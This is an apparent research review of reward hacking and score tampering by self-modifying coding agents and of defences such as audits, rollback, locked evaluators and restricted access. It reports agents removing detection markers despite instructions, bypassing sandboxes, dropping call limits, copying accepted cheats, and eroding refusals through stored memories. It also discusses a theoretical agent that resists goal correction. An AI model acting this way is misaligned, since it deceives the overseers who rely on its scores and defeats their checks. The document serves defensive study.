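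Information about the benchmark's private tests could have reached the harness and allowed shortcuts. The fixed prompt, which *Hyperagents* reprints, shows the diagnosing model these tests for a task the agent has attempted, and the only safeguard is an instruction not to propose anything specific to that task. The large gains with other models on SWE-bench do not rule out such a leak, because those models were tested on the same benchmark. The Polyglot result is more reassuring because most of its tasks were unused.

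### An improver that edits itself

The DGM's diagnosis prompt stays fixed, so the agent can get better at carrying out improvements but not at choosing their general direction. HyperAgents removes this limit by combining a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which edits both the task agent and itself.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on tasks where skill at the task does not make an agent better at rewriting code. One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The full system reached a median accuracy of 0.71 on test papers, while a version whose original meta agent wrote every edit stayed at 0. In a robotics task, the full system scored 0.372 and the other version scored 0.213. The 0 is less dramatic than it looks because the starting agent failed every paper by answering in the wrong format, so part of the early improvement was learning how to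 submit an answer.

Another experiment directly measured how well meta agents could improve a task agent in a new field, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. The researchers froze each meta agent, gave it 50 iterations to improve the task agent, and recorded the gain in test score, which they called imp@50. The original meta agent had a median gain of 0, while meta agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics had a median gain of 0.63.

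When the researchers transferred only the evolved meta agent and started from the original task agent, the gain was still 0.62. Transferring only the task agent gave 0.10, though results varied widely across the five runs. Most of the benefit therefore came from a better way of making improvements, which is the clearest evidence that editing the strategy can speed up later progress.

The transferred agents mainly gave the system a head start. When it could keep editing its meta agent for 200 iterations, it reached 0.61 from scratch and 0.64 with the transferred agents, a difference within the margin of error. Progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations, and Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

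Several meta agents had written code to record the scores of every generation and compare recent averages with earlier ones. They also kept a memory file of conclusions. In one entry, an agent noted that generation 66 had accepted 94% of papers, attributed this to an overcorrection in generation 65, and planned stricter criteria for the next attempt. These are sensible research habits, but they would also help an agent find shortcuts, because a log of scores shows which edits raised the score without showing whether the agent improved or found a shortcut. The paper acknowledges that its fixed evaluator and hidden test tasks do not stop an agent from gaming the training tasks.

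### Auditing the public runs

Zhang and colleagues reported no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the DGM's main runs. In a separate experiment, however, one agent removed the markers that researchers used to detect hallucinated tool use. Wang and colleagues later searched the published runs of the DGM, HyperAgents and three other systems for a broader class of problems. They labelled each suspicious edit by the obligation it breaks and by the stage of the loop where the problem occurs: execution, evaluation, selection, recording or propagation.

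| Obligation | What it requires | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | The measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it | Reporting how many answers have the right format as accuracy |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches what happened | Replacing the true accuracy with 1.0 |
| Procedural integrity | The code follows the agreed procedure | Changing how the evaluator computes a score |
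| Authorization and access | Actions stay within permitted limits | Reading held-out data |
| Protected artifacts and state | Protected files keep their contents | Editing a test that guards against cheating |
| Provenance | Each result has the correct source | Crediting one version with another's score |
| Completeness | Every required item is present | Deleting a difficult test |

Real runs come without verified labels, so the researchers built a test set for their auditors from recorded changes. The changes came from the DGM, HyperAgents and AFlow, a system that searches for good sequences of model calls. GPT-5.6 Sol inserted pairs of edits into each change. Both edits in a pair were in the same place and had the same apparent purpose, but only one broke an obligation. This made it harder for an auditor to succeed by recognizing Sol's coding style. The test set had about 1,800 examples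 for each of two tasks. In the easier task the auditor judged a marked piece of code, and in the harder one it had to find the bad lines in the whole change.

Claude Opus 5 did best on the easier task, with 90.4% accuracy. On the harder one, GPT-5.6 Sol found 86.7% of the bad edits and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the harmless ones. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna found 74.9% and wrongly flagged 6.3%. It also cost about $8 for the whole test, compared with $244 for Sol, so the researchers chose Luna to audit the real runs. A small Qwen model trained for the job found 83.4% of the bad edits but also flagged 81.2% of the harmless ones, so it would be of little use without a second check.

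| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Findings carried by the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Lineage unavailable |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems) uses a fixed meta agent to write new agents. ScientistOne, an automated research system, edits the files of its research tasks but not its own harness. In the DGM and HyperAgents, some findings from the first ten iterations were still active in the final best agent, 80 to 100 iterations later, which is good evidence that these systems can keep a questionable edit for a long time.

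### Do the findings mean faster shortcuts?

The percentages are less certain than they look in the table. Luna's false-positive rate is per edit, and one iteration can contain many edits. If an iteration had 15 harmless edits, each with an independent 6.3% chance of a false alarm, Luna would flag at least one of them 62% of the time, which is close to the DGM's rate. Ordinary edits should cause fewer false alarms than this, because the harmless edits in the test closely resembled tampering. Luna also missed a quarter of the bad edits, which would make the true rate higher. The researchers checked a sample of Luna's findings by hand, but the main paper gives no accuracy figure for real edits.

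The breakdown by type is even less reliable. Luna assigned the correct stage to 40.2% of the bad edits in the test and the correct obligation to 46.0%, counting the edits it missed as errors. In HyperAgents, 59% of the findings were in the evaluation stage, even though the official evaluator was outside the code the agent could change. Some of those edits probably affected the agent's own measurements and not the score used for selection.

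A finding is not necessarily a shortcut, because the labels don't depend on whether the edit raised the score or what the agent intended. The audit counts both a mislabelled log entry and an edit that fakes a perfect result as findings. Both deserve correction, but only the faked result gives the agent an unfair advantage in selection.

The number of findings in the final agents is not evidence of such an advantage either. At 0.94 findings per iteration, a HyperAgents version with five or six ancestral edits would carry about five findings even if the findings had no effect on selection. To learn whether selection favours them, researchers could compare findings per edit among the winner's ancestors with findings per edit in the rest of the archive.

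The ranking of the systems does not support the idea that self-modification speeds up shortcuts. ADAS, whose improver never changes, has the highest shortcut rate, and HyperAgents, whose improver can rewrite itself, comes second. The ranking is not evidence against the idea either, because the systems also differ in their tasks, models and typical edit size. The runs with frozen improvers in the DGM and HyperAgents experiments would have made a better comparison, but Wang and colleagues excluded them from the audit.

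A direct test would run two versions of one system with the same model, tasks, acceptance gate and computing budget. In one version the original meta agent would write every edit, and in the other improved meta agents would take over. The computing budget has to be equal because an evolved agent can make more model calls within one iteration. The researchers would count shortcuts, which are edits that raise the selection score but not a held-out score, and real gains, which raise both. If shortcuts became more common per round but not per proposal, self-modification would only be speeding up the search. If they also became more common per proposal, the agent would be getting better at finding them.

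Researchers could also adapt imp@50 to count shortcuts. They would freeze an original and an evolved meta agent, give each the same clean task agent, and count the shortcuts each produced in 50 iterations. The evolved meta agent could produce more shortcuts or fewer, since *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* found less reward hacking in later versions of its agent.

### Inheritance through memory

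An agent can pass on a shortcut without changing its code. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a simulated customer-service agent stored its past actions and the customer ratings they received. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested it on the same ten requests. Its behaviour was stable at first but much worse at round 60. The researchers found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then begun to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. This was a single simulation with a small test, but it shows how an agent can generalise from one rewarded shortcut.

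The researchers then tested seven models on 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. They gave each model an invented history in which a simple action had usually received good feedback, then a case where that action was wrong. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro told a person with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. No model acted unsafely without the history, but with it even leading 2025 models such as GPT-5 acted unsafely in more than 60% of cases. Because Shao and colleagues designed the histories to be misleading, the result measures how easily memory can mislead a model, not how often it does so in normal use.

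Memory can also spread harm unrelated to shortcuts. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds solving software bugs and saving lessons from its attempts. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4% with the lessons in its context. The bug-fixing score did not measure refusals, so a gate using that score would not have detected the drop. Adding an instruction to treat memories as references and decide independently raised the refusal rate to only 66.9%. The instruction also reduced unsafe actions in the misleading-history cases, but only from 71.8% to 51.4%.

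A similar result for AFlow, which had the lowest rate of findings in the harness audit, shows that auditing edits one at a time can miss harmful ones. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, AFlow improved a coding workflow by adding a step that made three attempts and combined them. An auditor looking for tampering would have had no reason to flag this step, but refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. When the attempts differed, the workflow tended to favor the more detailed answer, which could also be the more dangerous one.

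### Copying from shared records

Archives let an agent learn from other versions as well as from its direct ancestors. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied a similar arrangement in teams of coding agents. The agents did not rewrite themselves, but they could read one another's submissions and see whether the system had accepted each one. The problems came from ImpossibleBench, in which a faulty test rejects every correct program. The agents had instructions not to special-case the test and to report any task they could not complete.

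Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, the model that Wang and colleagues used as an auditor. It cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The effect held when Vaid planted the record and changed only one feature of it, so the fact that some problems invite more cheating than others does not fully explain it.

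The record showed agents a method that worked and suggested that the system allowed it. To separate these effects, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. They copied it far more often when it was labeled accepted, but most still copied it when it was labeled rejected. Stating the acceptance rule had an effect even without an example to copy. When agents working alone read that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in a team with an empty record and no such statement. A self-modifying agent usually has this kind of information because it needs to know what the gate accepts.

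Not every model copied the cheats it saw. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them. This difference between models may not hold in other settings. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) also tested copying between agents. Vaid notes that in that study, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied hacks from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5. The study also found that agents based on small open models could induce reward hacking in stronger ones. Some hacks survived when the system combined candidates from several agents, so adding a better model or choosing among more candidates does not reliably remove them.

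The habit of cheating could carry over to new work. Vaid gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, with nothing in the record. Of those shown an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes from the first, the rate was 39%, so the full conversation seems to pass on more of the habit than notes do. A stored history of ratings can still be enough to establish a bad rule, as it was for Shao and colleagues' service agent.

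In Vaid's experiments, no honest program could pass the faulty test, so an agent could get its work accepted only by cheating. In an ordinary archive, honest improvements also get high scores, and a self-modifying agent can copy those instead, so the rate of copying cheats could be much lower.

### Auditing edits before they spread

A shortcut is easiest to remove before any other version builds on it. An auditor can read each proposed edit before the gate accepts it, and Luna's results give a rough idea of how much this would help. If the auditor in the model above catches 74.9% of shortcuts, the same share as in the seeded test, the average wait for the first undetected one rises from 10.5 rounds to about 40. Doubling the number of proposals per round cuts the wait to about 20. Over 80 rounds of 10 proposals each, the chance that at least one shortcut gets through is still 87%.

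An auditor of this quality delays the problem considerably but does not prevent it over a long run. Running the same auditor again may add little, because it could miss the same edit for the same reason. A stronger model would catch more, but it would cost more and might raise more false alarms. Each false alarm delays or blocks a real improvement unless a person can check it quickly.

Vaid's results suggest that a model's job affects how it handles cheats. Luna often copied accepted cheats as a worker, but approved just 1 of 172 as a reviewer that only had to accept or reject code. Its reviews kept bad code from being accepted but did not keep other agents from learning the method, since 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats in the record also cheated.

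### Rolling back a lineage

If an audit finds a shortcut only after many later edits, the designers can return to an earlier version. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied how to do this with programs that must check permissions before acting. Language models edited the programs to make them more efficient. One effective edit made a program store each permission and recheck it only when the user's access token changed. The edited program passed every test, but the researchers then added a new rule that let administrators revoke a permission without changing the token, and the program kept using revoked permissions.

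The edit was correct under the rules when the gate accepted it, so it was not reward hacking. But it created the same problem as a shortcut discovered late, because later versions had inherited the faulty code and their old scores still made them look good. Across 48 runs, some of which used the DGM's own archive code, selection by stored scores kept an unsafe program to the end in 22. The archives in those 22 runs all contained a correct program too. When the researchers recalculated the scores with the new tests and continued the search, all 48 runs ended with a program that passed those tests, though independent tests still found unsafe behaviour in 3 of them.

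Rejecting new edits is not enough either if the current version is unsafe, because many gates keep that version when every proposal fails. In 14 cases where the current program and both proposals had failed, the study found that returning to the original program restored safety every time, while keeping the current one never did. But the original must also pass the current tests. After another change to the rules, no earlier program was valid, so the safe choice was to pause until the editor produced a valid one.

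Repairs also worked better when the models started from the original program instead of the faulty version. The researchers gave the editing models six generations to fix 42 faulty programs. When the models edited the faulty version, 14 programs were still unsafe at the end, compared with only 1 when they edited the original. Devstral repaired its programs from either starting point, while Qwen benefited most from starting with the original.

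Programs that used a rollback rule with up-to-date tests ended fully correct and still cost over 43% less to run than the original, before counting the cost of testing. The conditions were favourable, though. Zhang and colleagues began with a correct program and an exact statement of what it was allowed to do, and a coding agent's designers may have neither.

Rollback is harder when the faulty edit is old. Suppose the shortcut entered a DGM lineage at iteration 8 and auditors find it at iteration 80. Returning to iteration 7 also discards the legitimate edits made since then. The designers could try to reapply them, but some may depend on the faulty code, and every resulting version needs a new evaluation. A single DGM run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Frequent audits therefore save work as well as limit harm, and a faster agent needs them more often.

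The designers also have to decide what later agents may read about the removed edit. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents read a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat and penalized the agent responsible. The share of agents copying the cheat fell only from 96% to 68%. Deleting every trace of the edit would prevent copying, but a later agent could find the same shortcut again. A short description of the mistake without the working code might be a reasonable compromise. Vaid found that agents picked up much less cheating from written notes than from a full conversation, but did not test whether removing a rejected cheat from the record stops its spread.

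## When the agent can alter what scores it

Audits and rollbacks help only if the scores still measure the agent's work. An agent that can change its scoring can make a bad version look good in the current round and in every later comparison that uses the stored score.

### Why tampering is cheap

To raise a coding agent's pass rate from 50% to 60%, a real improvement must help it solve another tenth of the benchmark without making it fail tasks it already solves. The DGM needed 80 iterations to get from 20% to 50%. An edit to the scoring, by contrast, changes the result on every task at once and takes the same effort however hard the tasks are. In Wang and colleagues' example, two lines were enough to record an accuracy of 1.0, and they would work even on a benchmark of unsolved problems.

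Tampering also becomes more efficient relative to real improvement as a run goes on. Once a search has found the easy improvements, each further point takes more proposals, while tampering takes the same effort as before.

This can all happen without any intent to deceive. An evaluator usually depends on things the harness produces, such as log entries, file names and the format of the answers. An agent that reorganises its logs for good reasons can break a checker that reads them. The gate rejects the edit if the breakage lowers the score and keeps it if the breakage raises the score. Suppose 2% of edits break the scoring by accident, half lowering the score and half raising it. Nearly all of the accidents that pass the gate will then make the agent look better than it is.

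### The missing markers

Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem when they gave the DGM a goal other than fixing bugs. When its context grew very long, the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tended to invent tool use, writing out a command and its result as ordinary text without running anything. In one log it reported that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds, though it had run none, and explained that this speed was normal because the tests only imitated the database program. The invented log stayed in the context. Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, notes in its summary *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the agent later took the log as evidence that its code worked.

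Sakana AI describes these invented logs as reward hacking. They do not fit the definition used here, because the benchmark runs its own tests, so inventing a passing result earns no points. Reward hacking in this sense occurred when the researchers measured the problem with a score and asked the DGM to raise it.

To detect invented tool use, the harness wrote special markers into its log whenever a tool really ran. A checker then searched the model's plain-text output for those markers. If it found any, the model had imitated a tool call. The method worked only if the model copied the markers along with the rest of the log format.

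Each version of the agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. Zhang and colleagues thought three were enough because an agent that invented tool use on one task was likely to do so on others. A task earned up to one point for having no invented tool use. It could earn a second point only if it had none and the model had used tools in all its calls. The final score was the average over the three tasks, so it ran from 0 to 2. The researchers hid the checking functions from the agent while it modified itself and told it not to change the markers.

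The run lasted 150 iterations. Version 96 scored 1.67, the second-highest result, and Zhang and colleagues judged that it had made honest progress. Its ancestors had first improved the logging of tool calls so that the harness could better detect invented ones. They then tried remedies such as deleting an invented result from the model's output when no tool had run. That remedy is close to gaming the score, because it also removes the text that the checker looks for. But if the deleted text is also kept out of the context, the agent can no longer mistake it for a real test result, and that mistake was the main harm.

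Version 114 reached a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications. Its harness had stopped writing the markers and instead stored each tool call as a structured entry with the tool's name, input and result. The model no longer had markers to copy, so the checker found none. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that the agent had not solved the underlying problem.

The edit broke an explicit instruction and the score was 2.0, but the edit's purpose is unclear. A comment in the new code describes it as using a "structured format instead of text markers", as a programmer might describe an ordinary tidy-up. Since the checker was hidden, the model may not have understood what the markers were for, or it may have guessed their purpose and removed them deliberately.

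Zhang and colleagues add that this kind of hacking happened more often when the agent could see the checking functions, though they give no rates. Hiding the functions helped but could not protect the markers, because the agent's own code wrote them. The researchers found the tampering by reading the archive, which stores every change. Anyone choosing by score would have picked version 114 over version 96. With only three tasks per version and 150 iterations, even an untampered perfect score would have been weak evidence.

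### Which agents gain by rewriting their goals

Version 114's perfect score made the DGM more likely to choose it as a parent for new versions, regardless of the model's intent. An agent that plans ahead could also tamper on purpose, because it foresees the effect on its reward. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when such an agent would have a reason to tamper. The paper's idealised agent has a utility function, which gives each situation a value between 0 and 1, and any action the agent takes can also replace that function.

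Let h_k be everything that has happened up to step k, and let u_t be the agent's utility function at the present step t. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The paper compares three kinds of agent:

- A hedonistic agent maximises the sum of γ^(k−t) · u_(k+1)(h_k) over all future steps. It judges each step by the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent maximises the sum of γ^(k−t) · u_t(h_k). It uses its current utility function, but predicts its future actions as if no modification could change them.
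- A realistic agent maximises the same sum as the ignorant one, but correctly predicts how it will act after each modification.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose ten games remain, a win is worth 1, any other result is worth 0, and there is no discounting. If the agent keeps its original utility function, it will win six games. If it replaces the function, every move will look equally good to it, so it will play carelessly and win only one.

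| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Rewrite |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keep |

Only the hedonistic agent gains by rewriting its goal, because it counts the ten points that its future self will award for nothing. The ignorant agent expects to play equally well whether or not it rewrites its goal, so it has no preference and may ruin itself by accident. The realistic agent predicts that rewriting its goal would mean five fewer wins.

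Everitt and colleagues prove general versions of all three results. For a hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that always returns 1 is the best plan in every situation. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal plan, its actions stay optimal by its original utility function after every modification it makes, even if it can make any modification at any time. It can still make useful changes, such as rewriting itself to run faster, so the designers do not need to penalise self-modification as such.

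The result implies that a realistic agent will keep its original goal even if that goal is wrong. It will resist designers who try to correct its utility function, and if it is supposed to learn its goal over time, it has a reason to switch the learning off. The proof also assumes that the agent knows what its modifications will do, but a language model that edits its harness often has to run the new version to find out.

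The theorem has another gap that matters more for tampering, because it covers changes to the utility function but not to the information that the function receives. In the chess example, the utility function returns the reward reported by the chess program. If the agent could make that program report a win every time, its current utility function would assign the change a value of 10. The realistic agent would then tamper with the chess program and leave its own goal unchanged.

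### Tampering with the reward function or its inputs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) covers both routes. Reward function tampering changes the program that computes the reward, or the feedback people use to correct that program. Input tampering changes what the program receives. Version 114 of the DGM is an example of input tampering, because the checker stayed the same but no longer received the markers it needed.

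The paper uses causal diagrams to find out when an agent has an incentive to tamper with its reward function. The incentive exists if the agent can change the function and doing so would increase its reward. The agent can have this incentive only if a chain of arrows leads from its actions, through the reward function, to the reward it is trying to maximise, but such a chain doesn't guarantee that the incentive exists.

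The running example is a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

R = d × (diamonds in the goal area) + r × (rocks in the goal area).

The designers want diamonds and no rocks, so the correct settings are d = 1 and r = −1. But the agent starts with faulty settings that reward rocks. If it passes the square where the user stands, the user corrects the settings. The agent can also step on two other squares that flip d and r between −1 and 1. An agent that maximises the reward it receives will set both to 1 and collect both diamonds and rocks. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it earns 3 points a step, compared with 1 for collecting only the diamond.

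One remedy is to make the agent evaluate every plan with the reward function it has now. The agent then gains nothing by changing the settings later, because it does not use the later settings to judge the plan. But it can have the same drawback as the realistic agent. If it takes into account that a correction would change its later behaviour, it will avoid the user and go on collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues describe a variant that plans as if it would always act on its current reward function. This agent has no reason to avoid the user or flip the settings. In the example, it passes the user, receives the correction and collects diamonds. The variant is easier to correct but does less to protect a good reward function from accidental changes.

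Another remedy is to have the agent pursue a reward function it can learn about but cannot influence. In one version, the agent treats the designers' true goal as unknown and infers it from their feedback. On the grid, it goes to the user as soon as possible to find out what to collect. But somebody has to specify how feedback relates to the true goal, including feedback the agent has corrupted.

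A second version avoids this by having the agent work out what reward function it would have received if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. On the grid, that policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent infers that the user would then have set the reward to favour diamonds, and acts accordingly. Both versions can require a lot of computation, and both give the agent a reason to seek information, possibly in unwelcome ways such as interrogating the user.

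To show input tampering, the paper changes the grid so that the agent and its reward function see only four squares at a time. The agent can add fake diamonds to this view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. If it covers all four squares with fake diamonds and walks to the goal area, it gets the maximum reward without moving a real diamond.

A reward function that takes the full history of actions and observations as input could withhold reward for this, because the history includes the moment when the agent added the pictures. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task. But the function in their argument rewards only an agent that follows that exact policy, and a designer who knew the policy could program it directly. A more practical idea is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. If the agent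 has a good model of its surroundings, its beliefs still give the correct number of diamonds when some of those in its view are fake. This works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs accurately and the observations sometimes reveal whether the task is done.

These remedies remove the incentive to tamper under stated assumptions, but they do not fix a bad reward function. A coding agent with no incentive to alter its tests could still pass them with a lookup table. Everitt and colleagues prefer changing the agent's incentives over restricting its access to the scoring, because they expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most restrictions. For today's self-modifying agents, restricting access is often more practical, because an engineer who builds a harness around a commercial language model can control which files the model may write to but not how it values the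 future.

### Selection without a wish for reward

The theory describes agents that compare possible futures and choose the one they value most, but selection can favour tampering even when no part of the system does this. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated organisms, includes an experiment that scored programs by how closely their output matched a target stored in text files. One evolved program deleted all the target files when it ran, although it had no goals and no knowledge that it was being scored.

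The same collection describes GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving their code. Researchers gave it a broken sorting program and tested whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. This was gaming a fixed test, since the tests did not change, whereas deleting the target files was tampering. Evolution produced both through the same process of variation and selection.

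EURISKO, a program that edited its own methods, produced an early case of a rule altering what scored it. The rule added its own name to the list of discoverers of valuable conjectures. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat identifies it as H59, one of the first rules the program wrote for itself. Its Worth soon reached 999, which excited Lenat until close monitoring showed him how the rule had got that score. The extra name may not have looked odd, because, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation, more and more of the program's concepts already listed a rule as their creator.

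H59 falsified the records that EURISKO used to calculate Worth, without changing the calculation itself. Lenat found this kind of trick particularly hard to prevent because the rules had full access to the program's code and could have changed any safeguard he added. He eventually set up a protected core that the rules couldn't modify.

Full access also led to accidents. Another rule was that all machine-made rules were terrible and should be eliminated. By luck, this was one of the first rules EURISKO chose to eliminate. This is closer to the ignorant agent's mistake than to reward hacking, because the rule did nothing to raise its own standing.

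The program also made real progress. Fleets it designed for a space-battle game won national tournaments in 1981 and 1982. Its internal records could have exaggerated how good the fleets were, but its rules could not alter the opponents in those tournaments.

Forty years later, self-modifying code that used language models had similar problems. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) started with a short program that prompts GPT-4 to improve another program and returns the highest-scoring version. They then ran this improver on its own code. One of the resulting improvers also beat the original on five tasks not used to develop it. On one of them, a logic problem called 3-SAT, it scored 75%, compared with 21% for the original.

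The scoring code for their main task contained a mistake. It divided the number of predictions that matched the correct answers by the number of test items, but the researchers had not considered that a program might return its predictions in an array of the wrong shape. One program did, and its "accuracy" was over 1000%. This can happen if the software compares every prediction with every answer instead of only with its own. With 20 items there would be 400 comparisons, and if half matched by chance, the score would be 200 / 20 = 10, or 1000%. This was gaming and not tampering, because the program had not altered the scoring code. The score was possible without any understanding of the mistake, and no correct program could have scored as high.

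The experiment also shows how selection can gradually remove a rule. Zelikman and colleagues set limits on how often a program could call the language model and the scoring function, but at first did not strictly enforce them. Most early programs stayed within the limits, but those that exceeded them performed better, so the improver selected them. Later versions often left out the written limits, supposedly to simplify the code, and at least one tried to create a new connection to the language model with a larger allowance.

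In a separate test, the scoring call included a setting that kept the programs in a sandbox, a restricted environment for running untrusted code. Out of 10,000 improvements proposed by GPT-4, 0.42% appeared to bypass the sandbox. When the researchers added a comment telling the model not to change the setting, the rate was 0.46%, not a statistically significant difference. In its comments, the model gave efficiency or something similar as the reason for the bypass, but Zelikman and colleagues caution that "intent" is poorly defined for such a model. Even at the lower rate, 500 proposals would have an 88% chance of including at least one that bypasses the sandbox, if proposals are independent. The loop would keep such a proposal if it scored well.

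The distinction between current and future utility functions is still useful for such loops when applied to the acceptance gate. Suppose the scoring code is part of the harness, and the gate runs each new version with that version's own copy. The gate is then hedonistic, because each version is scored by its own code, and an edit that makes that code return 100% will always win. If the gate instead scores each candidate with the code from before the edit, rewriting the scoring code gains nothing, just as it gains nothing for an agent that evaluates its plans with its current reward function.

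Using the old scoring code would not have stopped version 114, however, because the edit changed the log that the harness supplied to the DGM's checker, not the checker itself. To catch that, the researchers would have needed a separate record of which tools had actually run, made by a program the agent could not edit.

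## Limiting what the agent can read and write

A restricted interface gives the agent access only to the files and commands it needs for its work. The operating system or the program around the agent enforces the limits, so they hold even if the model ignores instructions. Instructions alone are a weak safeguard. Version 114 of the DGM removed the markers after the researchers had told it not to change them. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven frontier agents machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts and counted 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. Prompts about the validity of results lowered that rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted exploits they had recognised as invalid.

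### Read and write access for each part of the loop

Reading and writing need separate decisions because, as with the lookup table and the rewritten test script, they make different shortcuts possible. These are reasonable defaults for a self-modifying coding agent:

| Part of the loop | Read | Write | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task code | Yes | Only the part under repair | The agent can't do the work without it |
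| Its own harness | Yes | Yes, except code that supplies evidence to the evaluator | Most real improvements are harness edits, but so was version 114's |
| Visible tests | Yes | No | They show what correct behaviour looks like, though they also make a lookup table possible |
| Held-out data | No | No | A test the agent has seen is no longer held out |
| Scoring script | Preferably not | No | Reading it shows what it fails to check |
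| Selection rule | In outline | No | With write access, the agent could approve its own edits |
| Official logs and stored scores | Yes, for visible tasks | No | A false record misleads every later round |
| Error messages | In a short, fixed format | No | They help with debugging but can carry hidden data |

Hiding the scoring script is the most debatable of these choices. The reason to hide it is that the DGM's agents hacked more often when they could see the checking functions. But an honest agent that can't read the script may not know whether a solution failed because of a bug or a formatting error. The first paper-reviewing agent in HyperAgents scored 0 because its answers had the wrong format. A written description of the required format solves most of this problem.

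Keeping the selection rule secret helps less. Vaid's agents cheated more when they read that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, but a self-modifying agent can work out the rule from an archive of accepted and rejected versions. Preventing the agent from changing the rule matters more.

Logs are hard to protect because the harness often writes them, and the agent edits the harness. The simplest solution is to keep two logs, one that the agent can organise freely and one that it cannot edit, and to have the evaluator rely only on the second. *BenchShield* (2026) argues more generally that the boundary has to cover everything between what the agent can see or change and the final score. Most benchmark frameworks leave that boundary implicit in how they package their tasks.

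### AlphaEvolve's editable blocks

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs through repeated edits by language models, can change only the block of code that the user marks. It proposes new versions, runs and scores each one, and bases later proposals on those that score well. AlphaEvolve improves a program rather than its own harness, but designers could mark off part of a harness in the same way.

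The editable block can be as small as one function, as in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which used AlphaEvolve on a problem in geometry. The function took a fixed list of numbers describing a singularity (a point where a shape is not smooth) and returned a rank. The simulation, the choice of numbers and the scoring stayed outside the block.

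Marking a block limits what the model can edit, but the code inside it could still reach other files when it runs. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, therefore recommends further checks:

- Compare everything outside the block with the original, and reject the candidate if anything has changed.
- Reject code that uses certain Python features. The list includes `os` and `sys`, which give access to the machine, `inspect`, which can read the source code of other functions, and `eval` and `exec`, which run text as code and so could hide a forbidden command.
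- Keep the scoring logic in a separate file that the model never sees.
- Run the function twice on the same input and check that the outputs match, which catches candidates that rely on random luck.
- Be suspicious of a run that finishes in microseconds, since it has probably stored the answer.
- Test the winners on held-out data after the experiment.

Each check has gaps. A ban covers only the features someone thought to list. A lookup table passes the repeat test, while a legitimate algorithm that uses random numbers fails it unless the random seed is fixed. But the checks take few resources to run, and one may catch a shortcut that another misses.

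### Moving the evaluator outside

If the agent's code and the evaluator run in the same process, they share memory, so the code can replace a function the evaluator is about to call, without changing any file. If the evaluator runs in a separate process, it has its own memory, and the two can exchange data only through an agreed channel, such as an output file. The evaluator also needs its own copy of the scoring script, because a separate process doesn't help if it loads the script from a folder the agent can write to.

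In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) measured how well these protections work. Their agents had to improve machine-learning models for credit risk, image recognition and text sentiment. Each workspace held the training code, the evaluation script and all the data, including the test data. The researchers compared four sets of permissions, first using scripted attacks that tried both to change the evaluator and to read the test data during training. They ran 120 attacks under each set for each of two language models.

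| Permissions | Changing the evaluator worked | Reading test data worked |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 100% |
| Evaluator locked | 0% | 100% |
| Test data locked | 100% | 0% |
| Both locked | 0% | 0% |

"Locked" here means that the system computed the score with a clean copy of the evaluation script stored elsewhere. The agent could still edit its own copy, but the system ignored it. This is the same remedy as scoring a new version of the agent with the code from before its edit.

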